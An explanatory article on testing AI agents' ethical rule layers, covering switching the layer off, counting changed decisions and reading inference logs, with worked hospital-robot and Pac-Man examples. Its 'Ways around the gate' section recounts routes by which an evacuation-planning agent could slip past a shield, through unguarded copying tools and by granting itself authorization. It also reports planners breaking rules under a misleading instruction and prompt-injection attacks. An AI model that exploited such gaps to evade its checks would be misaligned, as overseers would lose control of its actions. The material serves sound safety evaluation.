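# Confirming that an AI agent uses its ethical rules: switching the rule layer off, counting changed decisions and reading its logs

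## Agents that keep their rules in a separate layer

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, sometimes carrying them out through a robot. Most current agents learn how to choose, from data or by trial and error. Their designers often also want them to follow certain written rules, such as that a car must stop at a red light. Designers can try to train the agent until it complies, or they can write the rules in a formal language and give them to a separate symbolic program, which checks what the learned part suggests before it takes effect. The separate program is called the rule layer, and the learned part is called the proposer.

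*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for keeping an agent's rules in a separate layer. Training by reward and punishment offers limited guarantees, does not explain why a behaviour complies, and must be repeated from scratch whenever the rules change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on one family of rule layers, notes that such a layer depends only on the specification, a simplified model of the environment, and the inputs and outputs it monitors, not on the learner's inner workings.

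Keeping the rules in a separate layer also makes them testable. An engineer can switch the layer off and watch what the rest of the agent does, which is called ablation. She can also count the decisions the layer changes and read its log of which rules applied at each decision. None of these tests works as cleanly on a rule that a network learned in training, because that rule is spread through the network's weights. Each test gives evidence about something different, and the results are easy to confuse if all three are described as showing that "the agent uses its rules".

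### One decision at a hospital door

For example, a delivery robot might carry meals and medicine to patients' rooms. At each door, it can either enter or wait. Its observation, x, consists of its camera image, its microphone signal and the delivery order on file.

A learned policy, π, turns the observation x into a proposal, p = π(x). Suppose the robot acquired this policy by reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy that maximizes its expected reward. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward that will follow each available action (the action's Q-value), and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. If the engineers reward finished deliveries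 and subtract a little for every minute, the robot will learn to go in almost always, because waiting takes time and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone is asleep.

A rule about sleeping patients can't be applied directly to camera pixels, so a fact extractor, F, turns x into the facts that the rules mention, such as "the patient is asleep". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main ethical rule layers built by then and found that the case studies either used very simple mechanisms for this step or had an oracle supply the facts. F can be trivial. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the user writes it as a Python function that maps each observation to a state of a simplified model, and in the easiest case the function just reads off the agent's coordinates. A hospital robot's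 F has a harder task and is probably a neural network that processes images of a bed in a dim room.

The rule layer, R, takes the facts and returns a verdict, R(F(x)): which actions the rules allow and which they forbid. Last comes the gate, G, which combines the verdict with the proposal into the action that the robot executes:

a = G(p, R(F(x)))

For this robot, G sets a = p if the verdict allows p and a = wait if the verdict forbids it. For example, when the robot reaches room 12 with a lunch tray, the policy proposes to enter, the fact extractor reports that the patient is asleep, the rule layer forbids entry, and the robot waits.

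Two of the four functions in that line, π and F, are probably learned, and R has no direct access to x. If F classifies a sleeping patient as awake, the robot will go in even though R applies its rules correctly.

### Three rules and their exceptions

The robot has three rules, and whatever they do not forbid is allowed.

- R1 forbids entry if the patient is asleep.
- R2 permits entry for urgent medicine, and beats R1.
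- R3 forbids entry if an isolation sign hangs on the door, and beats R2.

Rules like these belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Neufeld and colleagues need only obligation as a basic notion, because forbidding the robot to enter is the same as obliging it not to enter. An action has weak permission when no rule forbids it, and strong permission when a rule explicitly allows it as an exception. A robot that brings lunch to a patient who is awake has weak permission to enter, while R2 gives strong permission.

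R2 doesn't require the robot to do anything, though. A robot that waits outside with urgent medicine breaks none of the three rules. This rule layer can change "enter" to "wait" but never the reverse, so every decision it changes delays a delivery. To make the robot enter, the hospital would have to add an obligation, and the rules could then both require and forbid entry at the same door.

R1 and R2 conflict when a sleeping patient needs urgent medicine. The usual tool for such conflicts is the defeasible rule, which holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. The logic that Neufeld and colleagues use also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which only stop another rule from reaching its conclusion. Permissions like R2 are written as defeaters. When two rules conflict, a ranking determines which one wins.

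To prove a prohibition on entering, the theorem prover looks for a rule with that conclusion whose conditions hold. Every opposing rule must then either fail its own conditions or be outranked by a rule that does apply. When the patient is asleep, the medicine is urgent and the isolation sign is up, R1 and R3 support the prohibition and R2 opposes it. R3 outranks R2, so the prohibition stands. If the sign is removed, nothing outranks R2, so the proof fails and the robot may enter. R2 is a defeater, which means it can block R1 without being ranked above it. But whoever writes the rules must state that R3 outranks R2, or the urgent order would block the isolation rule as well.

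A rule fires when its conditions hold, so that it yields its conclusion; a stronger rule may still defeat that conclusion. With three yes-or-no facts there are eight kinds of door:

| Asleep | Urgent | Sign | Rules that fire | Verdict on entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | allow |
| yes | no | no | R1 | forbid |
| no | yes | no | R2 | allow |
| yes | yes | no | R1, R2 | allow (R2 beats R1) |
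| no | no | yes | R3 | forbid |
| yes | no | yes | R1, R3 | forbid |
| no | yes | yes | R2, R3 | forbid (R3 beats R2) |
| yes | yes | yes | R1, R2, R3 | forbid (R3 beats R2) |

The verdict is "allow" in three rows, each for a different reason. In one, no rule fired; in another, R2 fired with nothing to defeat; and in the third, R2 defeated R1. In all three cases, someone in the corridor would just see a robot go through a door.

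Practical rule sets also need to specify which actions and situations their terms cover. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives a traffic example in which a driver may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. A car can apply the exception only if its rule set also specifies that turning right counts as proceeding and that coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The robot likewise needs a statement that nudging the door open with its front bumper counts as entering.

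### Where the layer can sit

The formula a = G(p, R(F(x))) describes an agent that chooses an action before applying its rules, as in an ethical governor design. Dennis and Fisher trace this design to Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose governor for autonomous weapons intercepted proposals to use lethal force and vetoed any that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. Such a layer is reactive, so it can block a proposed action but cannot suggest a better one. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems in their survey only vetoed or ranked the underlying system's suggestions. They also reported that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab were trying to build a layer that would request more options when those available were not ethical enough.

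A shield is a rule layer that an algorithm computes from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment. In the definition Pranger and Könighofer use, the risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the engineer. One of their code examples has a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 15 steps, so the shield blocks an action if its risk over the next 15 steps exceeds 5%.

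The same shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is too risky, much as a governor does. The user decides what replaces it: a fixed safe action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value, which changes the learned behaviour least. A pre-shield gives the agent a mask, in effect a list of allowed actions to choose from. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a post-shield is easy to add to an existing agent, while a pre-shield is simple to add only when the learning algorithm has a masked version. However, a pre-shield leaves the final choice with the agent.

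Shields should also interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, states the strict ideal that a shield should override the agent if and only if the agent would otherwise surely violate the specification. With a probability threshold, the shield instead overrides the agent when a violation would otherwise be too likely. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, an agent that never tries anything unsafe acts as if it had no shield. Watching such an agent therefore can't show whether its shield is connected.

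Deontic reasoners, which draw inferences about obligations, prohibitions and permissions, can also filter an agent's actions before it chooses one. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a supervisor of this kind for an agent that plays Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. It sits between the policy and the module that works out the agent's state. At every step it translates the state into facts, gives the facts and rules to a theorem prover, removes the actions the prover finds forbidden, and lets the policy choose from the rest. Because the supervisor works out compliance afresh each time, the rules can change while the agent is running, whereas the classic shield is computed before the agent starts.

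A mask or supervisor applies the rules before the policy chooses, and the policy then takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. This makes no difference for a robot that can only enter or wait, because it must wait whenever entering is forbidden. If the robot can also call a nurse, a governor whose gate falls back on waiting will make it wait, while a masked policy will take its next-best choice, which may well be calling the nurse. The two robots have the same facts, rules and policy, but behave differently because of the gate. Masking also leaves no record of what the policy would have proposed without the rules. To find out, someone must run the policy again on the same observation with every option open.

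The robot can always wait, but other agents sometimes run out of permitted actions. Formally, a shield cannot exist where there is no safe action. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield offers the least risky actions. The Pac-Man supervisor scores each option as the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and passes along the best.

A rule layer can also be used only during training. In Neufeld's 2022 paper on provable compliance, a theorem prover monitors the agent during training without blocking any actions. Whenever the prover can derive that the rules forbid the agent's action in that state, the agent receives a fixed penalty, recorded separately from its ordinary reward. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, later refined the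 techniques. After training, the agent can run without the prover. Its actions then come from the policy alone, a = π(x), so the rules affect its decisions only through what the policy learned in training.

### Considered, fired, changed the decision

The claim that the robot used R1 at room 12 may mean any of three things. The layer may have considered R1 by checking whether the patient was asleep. R1 may have fired because the patient was asleep. Or R1 may have changed the decision, keeping the robot out when it would otherwise have gone in.

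The layer often checks a rule that doesn't fire, and a rule often fires without changing what the robot does. When a patient is awake and waiting for lunch, the layer checks all three rules, none fires, and the robot enters. When a patient is asleep but a cleaning cart blocks the doorway, R1 fires but changes nothing, because the policy already proposes to wait. R1 changes what the robot does only when the patient is asleep and the policy proposes to enter.

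Logs give evidence of which rules an agent considered and which fired. SPINdle, the theorem prover inside the Pac-Man supervisor, has an inference log that classifies every rule as discarded, applicable or defeated. A discarded rule is one whose conditions failed when the prover considered it. An applicable rule fired and prevailed, while a defeated rule fired but lost to a defeater or a higher-ranking rule. A shield's log is less informative about rules, because it can hold a risk figure for each action but no entry need correspond to "R1". Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find a synthesised shield about as hard to interpret as the learned system it guards.

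With a governor or a post-shield, changed decisions can be counted by recording the action the policy proposes (p) and the action the agent takes (a) at each decision, then comparing them. The change rate is the number of decisions where the two differ divided by the number examined. An inference log cannot replace this comparison because it does not record what the policy proposed. The count does not show which rule caused a change.

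Switching the layer off also measures changed decisions, but only in total, over whole shifts. Without the layer, the robot enters a room at nine o'clock and wakes a patient. A nurse then holds it up, so at ten it finds different conditions in the corridor than it otherwise would have. The comparison includes these knock-on effects, which a door-by-door count leaves out. However, it doesn't show which rule mattered where, and it misses any rule that fired without consequence.

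Switching off the whole rule layer can change a decision even when no rule fired. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that does its computing while the agent moves, for instance while a service robot travels down a corridor towards its next choice. The analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the method is limited to settings with an acceptable alternative, such as waiting. A hospital robot of this design would sometimes wait at a door only because the computation was late, and that wait would add to the count of changed decisions.

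R2 is a permission, which works by undoing another rule, so it never accounts for a decision that the layer changed. When the patient is asleep and the medicine is urgent, the robot proposes to enter, the layer allows it, and the count records no change. But if R2 is deleted, the robot waits, so R2 does determine what the robot does. Whether a rule "changed the decision" therefore depends on whether the agent is compared with a version that has no rule layer or a version that lacks only that rule.

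None of the three tests works at run time on an agent whose rule layer was used only during training. The agent has no layer to switch off, no point where the proposed and executed actions could differ, and no log after the last training episode. The rules may still be why it waits at the door. Finding out requires training a second agent without the penalties and comparing the two, as Neufeld did in 2022 with an ordinary Q-learning agent.

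## Switching the whole layer off

Switching off the whole rule layer suits a finished agent whose proposer was trained without the layer. A proposer trained behind a shield may never have had to avoid danger on its own, so switching off the shield tests its training as much as the rules.

### Running the test

For the hospital robot, the test has five steps.

1. Freeze the agent. Turn off learning, and keep the policy, the fact extractor and all settings the same in both arms (the runs with the layer and the runs without it). If the policy goes on learning, the arms soon contain two different robots.
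2. Choose starting states, such as which patients are asleep at nine o'clock and which orders are waiting. Give each one a random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events.
3. Run every starting state with its seed once with the layer on and once with it off. Shuffle the order, so that anything that drifts during the test affects both arms alike.
4. Record the proposal and the executed action at each decision, and the violations and completed deliveries in each run.
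5. Compare each run with its twin from the same start.

Pairing removes the differences between easy nights and hard ones. For example, *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes a language-model system that writes exercise plans for people with cancer, then audits and repairs each plan by fixed rules. On the same 300 profiles, the share of plans with no detected safety violation fell from 99.0% to 62.0% when the audit-and-repair step was removed. McNemar's test, the usual one for such pairs, uses only the profiles where the two versions got different results, and it shows that the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the percentages depend on the quality of the detector, because a system that enforces a checklist will score well on that same checklist.

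For that reason, testers should count violations from the true state of the environment rather than from the layer's log, which misses any violation that a wrong fact caused. This is easy in a simulator, which holds the true state, but in a real hospital someone has to check the rooms.

Attempts need a separate count too, because an agent that never tries anything forbidden also scores zero violations. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates on the actions of language-model agents, counts attempts and refusals separately. In 288 standard attack trials with the gate on, the agent attempted the forbidden call 122 times, and the gate refused all 122 attempts.

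The engineer must also check that switching the layer off disables all of its rules. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a business system with a software flag for disabling each of several safety layers. No flag disables its limits on which records an agent may reach, because the storage system enforces them separately. An "off" arm in that system still has some rules in force, so the comparison will understate the rules' effect. Feeding one plainly forbidden proposal to both arms before the test starts would reveal this kind of mistake.

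### What stands in for the layer

Removing the layer leaves a gap in the formula a = G(p, R(F(x))), and something has to fill it. Suppose that over one night the hospital robot comes to 200 doors, its policy proposes to enter every time, and the rules forbid entry at 40 of them. Suppose too that the facts are right and the robot visits each door once. Four versions of the gate would then give these results, with averages in the last row:

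| What decides | Entries | Entries that break a rule | Permitted deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule layer | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Nothing: every proposal passes | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| A blanket refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random refusal of 20% of proposals | 160 | 32 | 128 |

The usual way to switch the layer off is to let every proposal through, which measures the total effect of having the layer. That total includes more than the effect of the rules. For example, a shield that computes too slowly makes the robot wait, and a language-model agent learns something from the reason given with a refusal.

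Blanket refusal shows how easily an agent can reach zero violations. A layer worth installing has to complete more deliveries than blanket refusal does, so a violation count should always appear with a count of tasks done. Blanket refusal also tests the fallback action, which may not be safe. In the version of Pac-Man with a rule against eating ghosts, a ghost can walk into a Pac-Man who is standing still, and that counts as eating it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) therefore adds a rule against stopping when a ghost could move into him.

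Random refusal blocks as many entries as the rule layer but ignores what the rules require. In the table, each stops 40 entries, but the rules forbid only 8 of the entries that random refusal stops. The gap between 32 violations with random refusal and none with the rule layer is the part of the layer's effect that depends on what the rules require. This gap could turn out to be much smaller, because an agent that replans after every refusal might reconsider a bad plan whatever the reason for the refusal, and an agent with a limited number of steps has less time to do harm if refusals keep interrupting it.

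An experiment with warnings instead of blocks shows that this worry is realistic. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a monitor that warns a language-model agent when a tool has silently returned a bad result. As a placebo, a second version attached the same warning to the next result that passed the check. Over 57 workflows and two models, the real trigger beat the placebo by 0.88 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 6.1. Warning the agent after every result beat no warnings by 14 points for one model and 21 for the other. So the warnings may have helped, but there is no sign that their timing did. A sample of 57 workflows could have missed a small benefit from timing.

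Even if random refusals have the same probability per proposal as R1's, the number of refusals per night differs. A robot refused at random can ask again at the same door ten seconds later and probably get in, whereas R1 keeps refusing while the patient is asleep. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small, fast agent that hands a decision to a larger model when it seems stuck in a loop. Its random arm started with the real system's handover rate but did not produce the same number of handovers. On one benchmark, the probability had to rise from 1.9% to 3.9% over two more rounds, and handovers rose from 78 to 154. On another, the probability fell from 21.4% to 12.4%. The test froze each probability before the evaluation runs that used it.

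*FIRE* (2026), a study of run-time rules for language-model agents, uses more stand-ins. It compares five conditions on 30 tasks, with two attempts per task and condition, to separate the effect of the rules' content from the effects of their timing and of any generic check. That takes 300 attempts for one set of rules, which probably explains why most studies compare only on and off.

### After the first changed decision

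Two runs from the same start with the same seed are identical until the layer first changes a decision. The comparison is exact at that decision, because both robots are in the same corridor with the same facts and the same proposal, and only the action differs. From then on, the robots are in different situations.

Most runs reach that point quickly. If the layer changes each decision independently with probability c, the chance that a run of n decisions contains no changes is (1 − c)ⁿ. At a 2% change rate and 200 decisions a night, that is about 1.8%, so roughly 98 nights in 100 will split at some point. Sharing a seed doesn't help after the split if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, because one extra step by the robot shifts every later draw. It is better to give separate sequences to events the robot can't influence, such as when each patient falls asleep.

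Run-level and decision-level results can therefore differ without either being wrong. Suppose the robot finds the patient in room 12 asleep, waits, and comes back twice more before she wakes. The layer changed three decisions, but in the twin run without it, the robot went in the first time and committed one violation. The run-level figure tells a hospital how many patients the layer lets sleep, while an engineer who wants to know whether the rules determined a particular action needs the decision-level comparison, which the next section covers. Exercise plans avoid the problem because each profile produces one plan and no later decision depends on it.

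*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) argues that a fixed set of actions is needed to grade a rule layer like a spam filter, by plotting how many bad actions it catches against how many good ones it blocks. When blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, the layer affects which actions it is tested on, and grading it requires the theory of sequential control instead.

Chance differences between long runs can also look like an effect of the rule layer. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares customer-service agents with and without a gate that checks company policy. For one model, Qwen3.6-35B, the paper attributes the difference to run-to-run variation. The evidence is a replay of the ungated runs through the same rules, which would have fired in only 7 of 200 episodes. A gated run matches an ungated one until a rule first fires, so the replay is reliable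 and the gate could hardly have altered more than 3.5% of those episodes. This model's mistakes were mostly wrong flights or wrong payment details in requests that the policy allowed. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the rules would have fired in 24 of 100 episodes, and all 24 had ended in failure.

An engineer can measure churn directly by running the layer-off arm twice with different seeds. The two runs differ only by chance, so an effect of the layer has to stand out from that difference.

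### Pac-Man with and without his supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues ran one of the early on/off tests of a deontic reasoner, using the Pac-Man supervisor. The game has a 20 × 11 maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that move at random. Pac-Man scores 10 points per pellet, loses 1 point per time step, and gains 500 points for a win or loses 500 for a loss. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while. Eating a scared ghost earns 200 points, but the rule forbids it.

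They trained two policies with no rules. The "safe" policy does not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to avoid both. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each test lasted 100 games. In an extension the next year, Neufeld and colleagues trained for 250 games instead of 100 and ran 1,000 games per test. The ghost figures below are totals for the blue and orange ghosts.

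| Policy | Supervisor | Won (2021) | Mean score (2021) | Ghosts eaten per game (2021) | Won (2022) | Mean score (2022) | Ghosts eaten per game (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | off | 88% | 1189 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 1208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | on | 89% | 1193 | 0.03 | 91.4% | 1217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry | off | 87% | 1504 | 1.70 | 90.9% | 1608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | on | 92% | 1212 | 0.00 | 90.7% | 1210 | 0.043 |

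With the supervisor on, the hungry policy ate almost no ghosts, down from 1.7 a game, and its score fell by about 290 points in 2021 and 400 in 2022. Since 1.7 ghosts are worth about 340 points, the supervisor took away the forbidden points and left the rest of the play roughly as good as before. Switching the supervisor off made very little difference to the safe policy, which seldom went near a ghost. The same rules and theorem prover had a large effect on one policy and almost none on the other, so an on/off result applies only to that combination of policy and supervisor and can't be carried over to a new agent.

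Two results from the shorter run were not repeated in the longer one. In 2021, the hungry policy's win rate seemed to improve from 87% to 92% under the supervisor, but the difference vanished over 1,000 games. The 2021 run also had no violations in 100 games, but that is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per 100, and the 2022 runs had 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games.

In the vast majority of those 43 cases, the supervisor's records show no error of reasoning: Pac-Man stood between two scared ghosts with no permitted move, and the supervisor passed along the least bad action. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this and one rarer trap in a dead end are the only positions with no compliant move. A strength of the experiment is that the ghost count comes from the game itself, so it includes violations that the rules missed. In a 2021 test where only the blue ghost was forbidden, Pac-Man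 ate it once in 100 games. He and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the ghost became scared after he had moved, so no rule was triggered.

The experiment had no arm that refused actions at random, but the blue-ghost rule provides some of the same evidence. With the rule on, the number of blue ghosts the hungry policy ate fell from 0.89 to 0.01 a game, while the number of orange ghosts, which the rule doesn't cover, went from 0.81 to 0.79. Blocking that ignored the content of the rules would be expected to reduce both.

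The 2022 paper also tested a set of rules that came close to a blanket refusal. It put whole regions around the power pellets off limits, including the food in them, and Pac-Man ate no ghosts and won no games. A milder set banned only the power pellets' own cells, which in principle leaves every game winnable, and he won 13.9% of games. Part of the trouble was that the policy had no information about the ban. It kept ranking the forbidden direction first, and its second choice was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man would stay there until the game changed or a ghost caught him. An agent that moved at random with no supervisor ate about 14 ghosts in 1,000 games, fewer than the supervised hungry policy, and lost every game.

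The two arms may have tested slightly different agents, which would make the comparison less clean. In a variant where breaking the rule once lifted it for the rest of the game, violations went up. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the learner picking up rewards from the ghosts it was then allowed to eat, which suggests that the policy was learning with the supervisor in place. They report that the effect was small under the ordinary rule, where such rewards were rare.

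Others soon reused the set-up. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* reran the supervisor alongside its own encoding of the rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, over 1,000 games from one initial state. Much of the later work moved the rules into training, including Neufeld's penalties from a theorem prover and *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), where the agent learns to minimize its penalties for violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on the same line of work with an agent that learns under advisors who argue for and against applying each norm. The supervisor judges one move at a time, and the 2022 paper already noted that it could not plan ahead to avoid traps.

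### A shield around an evacuation planner

The same test is harder to control on a language-model agent, because the model's proposals vary from run to run and change in response to refusals. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports the test on planners that arrange medical evacuations in a military simulation. The planner proposes tool calls, such as sharing a casualty's record with a hospital or launching an aircraft. Rules limit where the record may go, who must first authorize sharing it, and how long an urgent casualty can wait.

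Their shield sits between the planner and the program that carries out the calls. It tries each call on a copy of the simulated world, where three monitors check the result. One checks where things are and where they could travel, another the order and timing of earlier events, and a third the wording of documents. The shield applies the strictest of the three verdicts, and a refused call never reaches the real simulation. Unlike the hospital robot's layer, this shield has to keep track of earlier calls, since many violations come from a series of calls that are each harmless alone.

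A small experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a language model small enough to run locally, as the planner. It ran 12 episodes in each of four arms, with and without a misleading instruction and with and without the shield. Given the misleading instruction, the planner reached the prohibited state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield (50%, 95% interval 25.4% to 74.6%) and in 0 of 12 with it (95% interval up to 24.2%). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split six violations this unevenly between two groups of twelve about once in 70 times. The shield therefore very probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

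The planner violated the rules in 6 of 12 unshielded episodes with the misleading instruction and in 1 of 12 without it. Kekatos and colleagues note that this difference is too small, with so few episodes, to say with confidence that the instruction caused it. They also warn against applying the 50% rate to larger models.

The shield refused 2.4 calls per episode when the planner had the misleading instruction and 4.6 when it did not, so it interfered most with planners that were rarely going to break a rule. Most of these were intermediate calls that the planner could work around. But a small model that meets several refusals in a row might fail to reach any goal, prohibited or not. Without a comparison arm that refused calls at random, the 12 episodes can't show whether the zeros came from the rules or just from obstruction.

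Kekatos and colleagues' tests on prepared sequences of calls, nine harmful and nine harmless, give better evidence that the content matters. A cruder guardrail, which refused to release, move or purge any protected record regardless of what had happened earlier, stopped only a third of the attacks and refused a third of the harmless sequences. The full shield in its strictest setting stopped all nine attacks and refused no harmless sequence. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that a test suite designed against a specification will produce results that favor it. The shield also made no mistakes on 400 randomized variations per domain, but these came from the same families of scenario.

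The main on/off comparison used a deterministic planner in place of the language model, so that only the shield differed between runs. The planner looks for the fastest evacuation using the mission, the tools and the travel times, but it has no access to the rules on releasing records. When the shield refuses a call, the planner's next step depends on the reason given. If the destination was wrong, it tries the next facility. If an authorization was missing, it requests one and tries again. The 400 episodes varied at random in whether the fastest facility was forbidden, whether a permitted one was reachable, whether the authorization already existed, and whether the record was protected.

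| | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

We can learn little about real planners from the 77%, because the designers chose the odds, but the other figures are more informative. The shield refused something in 308 episodes. In 248 of those (80.5%), the planner went on to make a permitted delivery, using a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. In the other 60, no permitted facility was in reach and the planner gave up. A shield that refused everything would also have had a 0% violation rate, but it would have prevented every delivery. This shield allowed every delivery that could have been made within the rules, and no rule layer could have done better here.

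The recovery rate depends on the planner as much as on the shield. The planner was a program written to interpret each kind of refusal correctly, and a language model might do worse. The simulation also gave the shield exact facts about where each record was and who had authorized what, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes a fact extractor would make.

Kekatos and colleagues also report several defects in their harness, the software that runs and scores the episodes. Each could have invalidated an episode without causing an error message, and the published results come from the corrected version. On/off tests are especially vulnerable to such defects because a broken connection between the shield and the planner looks the same as a shield that makes no difference. The shield itself had a separate bug. Two parts of it looked up the same authorization under different names, and it refused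 all 33 harmless variants that opened a properly authorized channel. The bug stayed hidden until the team ran randomized sequences, because none of the hand-written ones granted an authorization in that way.

### Ways around the gate

A shield can only block calls that pass through it. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools (for creating a record, copying one and deriving a summary from one) that skipped the check on where records may go. An attack that the shield stopped by one route could succeed by another, with no rule firing. They found each gap by a separate accident, one of them when a planner in a live run did things in an unusual order. They now run a coverage test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place records, and requires a refusal each time. All five such tools pass.

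The other failure involved forged evidence. The rule on releasing records depends on whether someone has authorized the release, but the agent had access to the tool that grants authorizations. It could authorize itself and then release the record, and the timing monitor accepted this. The log would have shown a valid authorization and a correctly applied rule. The repaired version records who issued each authorization and ignores any that came from the agent. In these trials the location monitor still refused the forbidden release, but Kekatos and colleagues had not planned this second check and do not claim that it would catch other kinds of forged evidence.

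They found both problems after finishing the rest of the evaluation, and then remeasured every number on the repaired shield. The earlier on/off comparisons had not exposed the problems because an on/off test covers only the routes that the agent takes during the test. If the planner never copies a record, the result is clean whether or not the copying tool is guarded.

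## Counting the decisions the layer changes

An on/off test compares whole runs, which drift apart once the layer has stepped in. Counting changed decisions avoids the drift by looking at one moment at a time: did the robot do something other than what it had just proposed? For an observation x with proposal p = π(x), let

D(x) = 1 if G(p, R(F(x))) ≠ p, and D(x) = 0 otherwise.

The change rate is the average of D(x) over the decisions examined. An engineer can compute it from a single run with the layer on, because D(x) compares the choices with and without the layer at each decision.

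### Changed, fired and decided

Suppose the hospital robot logs 1,000 door decisions.

| At the door | Decisions | Did a rule fire? | Did the action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule fires | 600 | no | no |
| A rule fires, and the verdict agrees with the proposal | 340 | yes | no |
| A rule fires and turns an entry into a wait | 60 | yes | yes |

At least one rule fired in 400 of the 1,000 decisions, so the firing rate is 40%. The layer changed 60 decisions, so the change rate is 6%. The 340 decisions where a rule fired but nothing changed include doors where R1 fired but the policy had already proposed to wait, and doors where R2 fired and allowed the robot to enter with urgent medicine.

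People also quote the share of decisions that a layer "decided", and this figure can be much larger. The gate needs a verdict at every door, and "allowed, because no rule fired" is a verdict. On that reading the layer decided all 1,000. A hospital manager who hears 100%, or even 40%, could easily conclude that the robot would misbehave that often without its rules, when it would have broken them 60 times. (That assumes the 60 patients really were asleep, which depends on the fact extractor.)

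The 6% also has a margin of error. If the decisions were independent, 60 changes in 1,000 would give a 95% interval of about 4.7% to 7.6%. They probably aren't independent, because a robot that has to wait comes back to the same door. The 60 waits might involve only 20 sleeping patients, so patients are worth counting as well as decisions.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports a "decided" share, the percentage of actions that the first layer of a defence settles without passing them on. The defence protects language-model agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The first layer checks where the arguments of a proposed action came from and labels the action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Ambiguous actions are checked against a list of trusted values, and a second language model judges any that are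 still unclear. One version of the first layer, a classifier trained on labelled runs, decided 96.1% of actions. The other, which used a search over labelled runs to combine hand-written detectors into rules, decided 54.0%.

Both figures count allowed actions as settled, so neither is a change rate. The rule version allows an action by default when no rule fires, so its 54.0% isn't a firing rate either. The classifier settled nearly twice as many actions as the rules, but the whole system blocked 96.8% of attacks with the classifier and 95.3% with the rules, so the share of actions settled doesn't track how well the system works.

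The change rate depends just as much on the mix of cases. About 39% of the runs in Sequeira and Iqbal's main dataset (2,081 of 5,380) contain a successful attack. A hypothetical layer that interfered with 95% of attacks and 5% of ordinary runs would interfere with about 40% of all runs in that dataset. If only 1% of runs contained an attack, it would interfere with about 6%, and more than four in five of those interventions would be in ordinary runs. An engineer who wants to know the rate in daily use therefore needs to count decisions made under those conditions.

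### Logging the proposal

Counting changed decisions requires a log of both the action the agent proposed and the action it executed. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, reports that its log for 50 test decisions recorded the time, the verdict, the tool or command, and whether a policy rule or a rate limit produced the verdict. The last item matters because a rate limit blocks calls regardless of what they do, so an engineer shouldn't count those blocks as effects of the rules. AgentWall can also ask the user to decide on a call. In those cases the log should include the user's answer, since a "yes" leaves the decision unchanged.

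A log can record a forbidden proposal if the gate is a post-shield, which receives the agent's proposed action, but not if it is a mask, which prevents forbidden proposals. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also describes action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The agent has already returned the original action by then, so the log can record it.

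If a layer uses projection to change a car's steering angle from 10.0 degrees to 9.9, that counts as a changed decision under the definition above. The layer could therefore have a high change rate but hardly alter the drive. For continuous actions like steering, the log should also record how far the layer moved each action.

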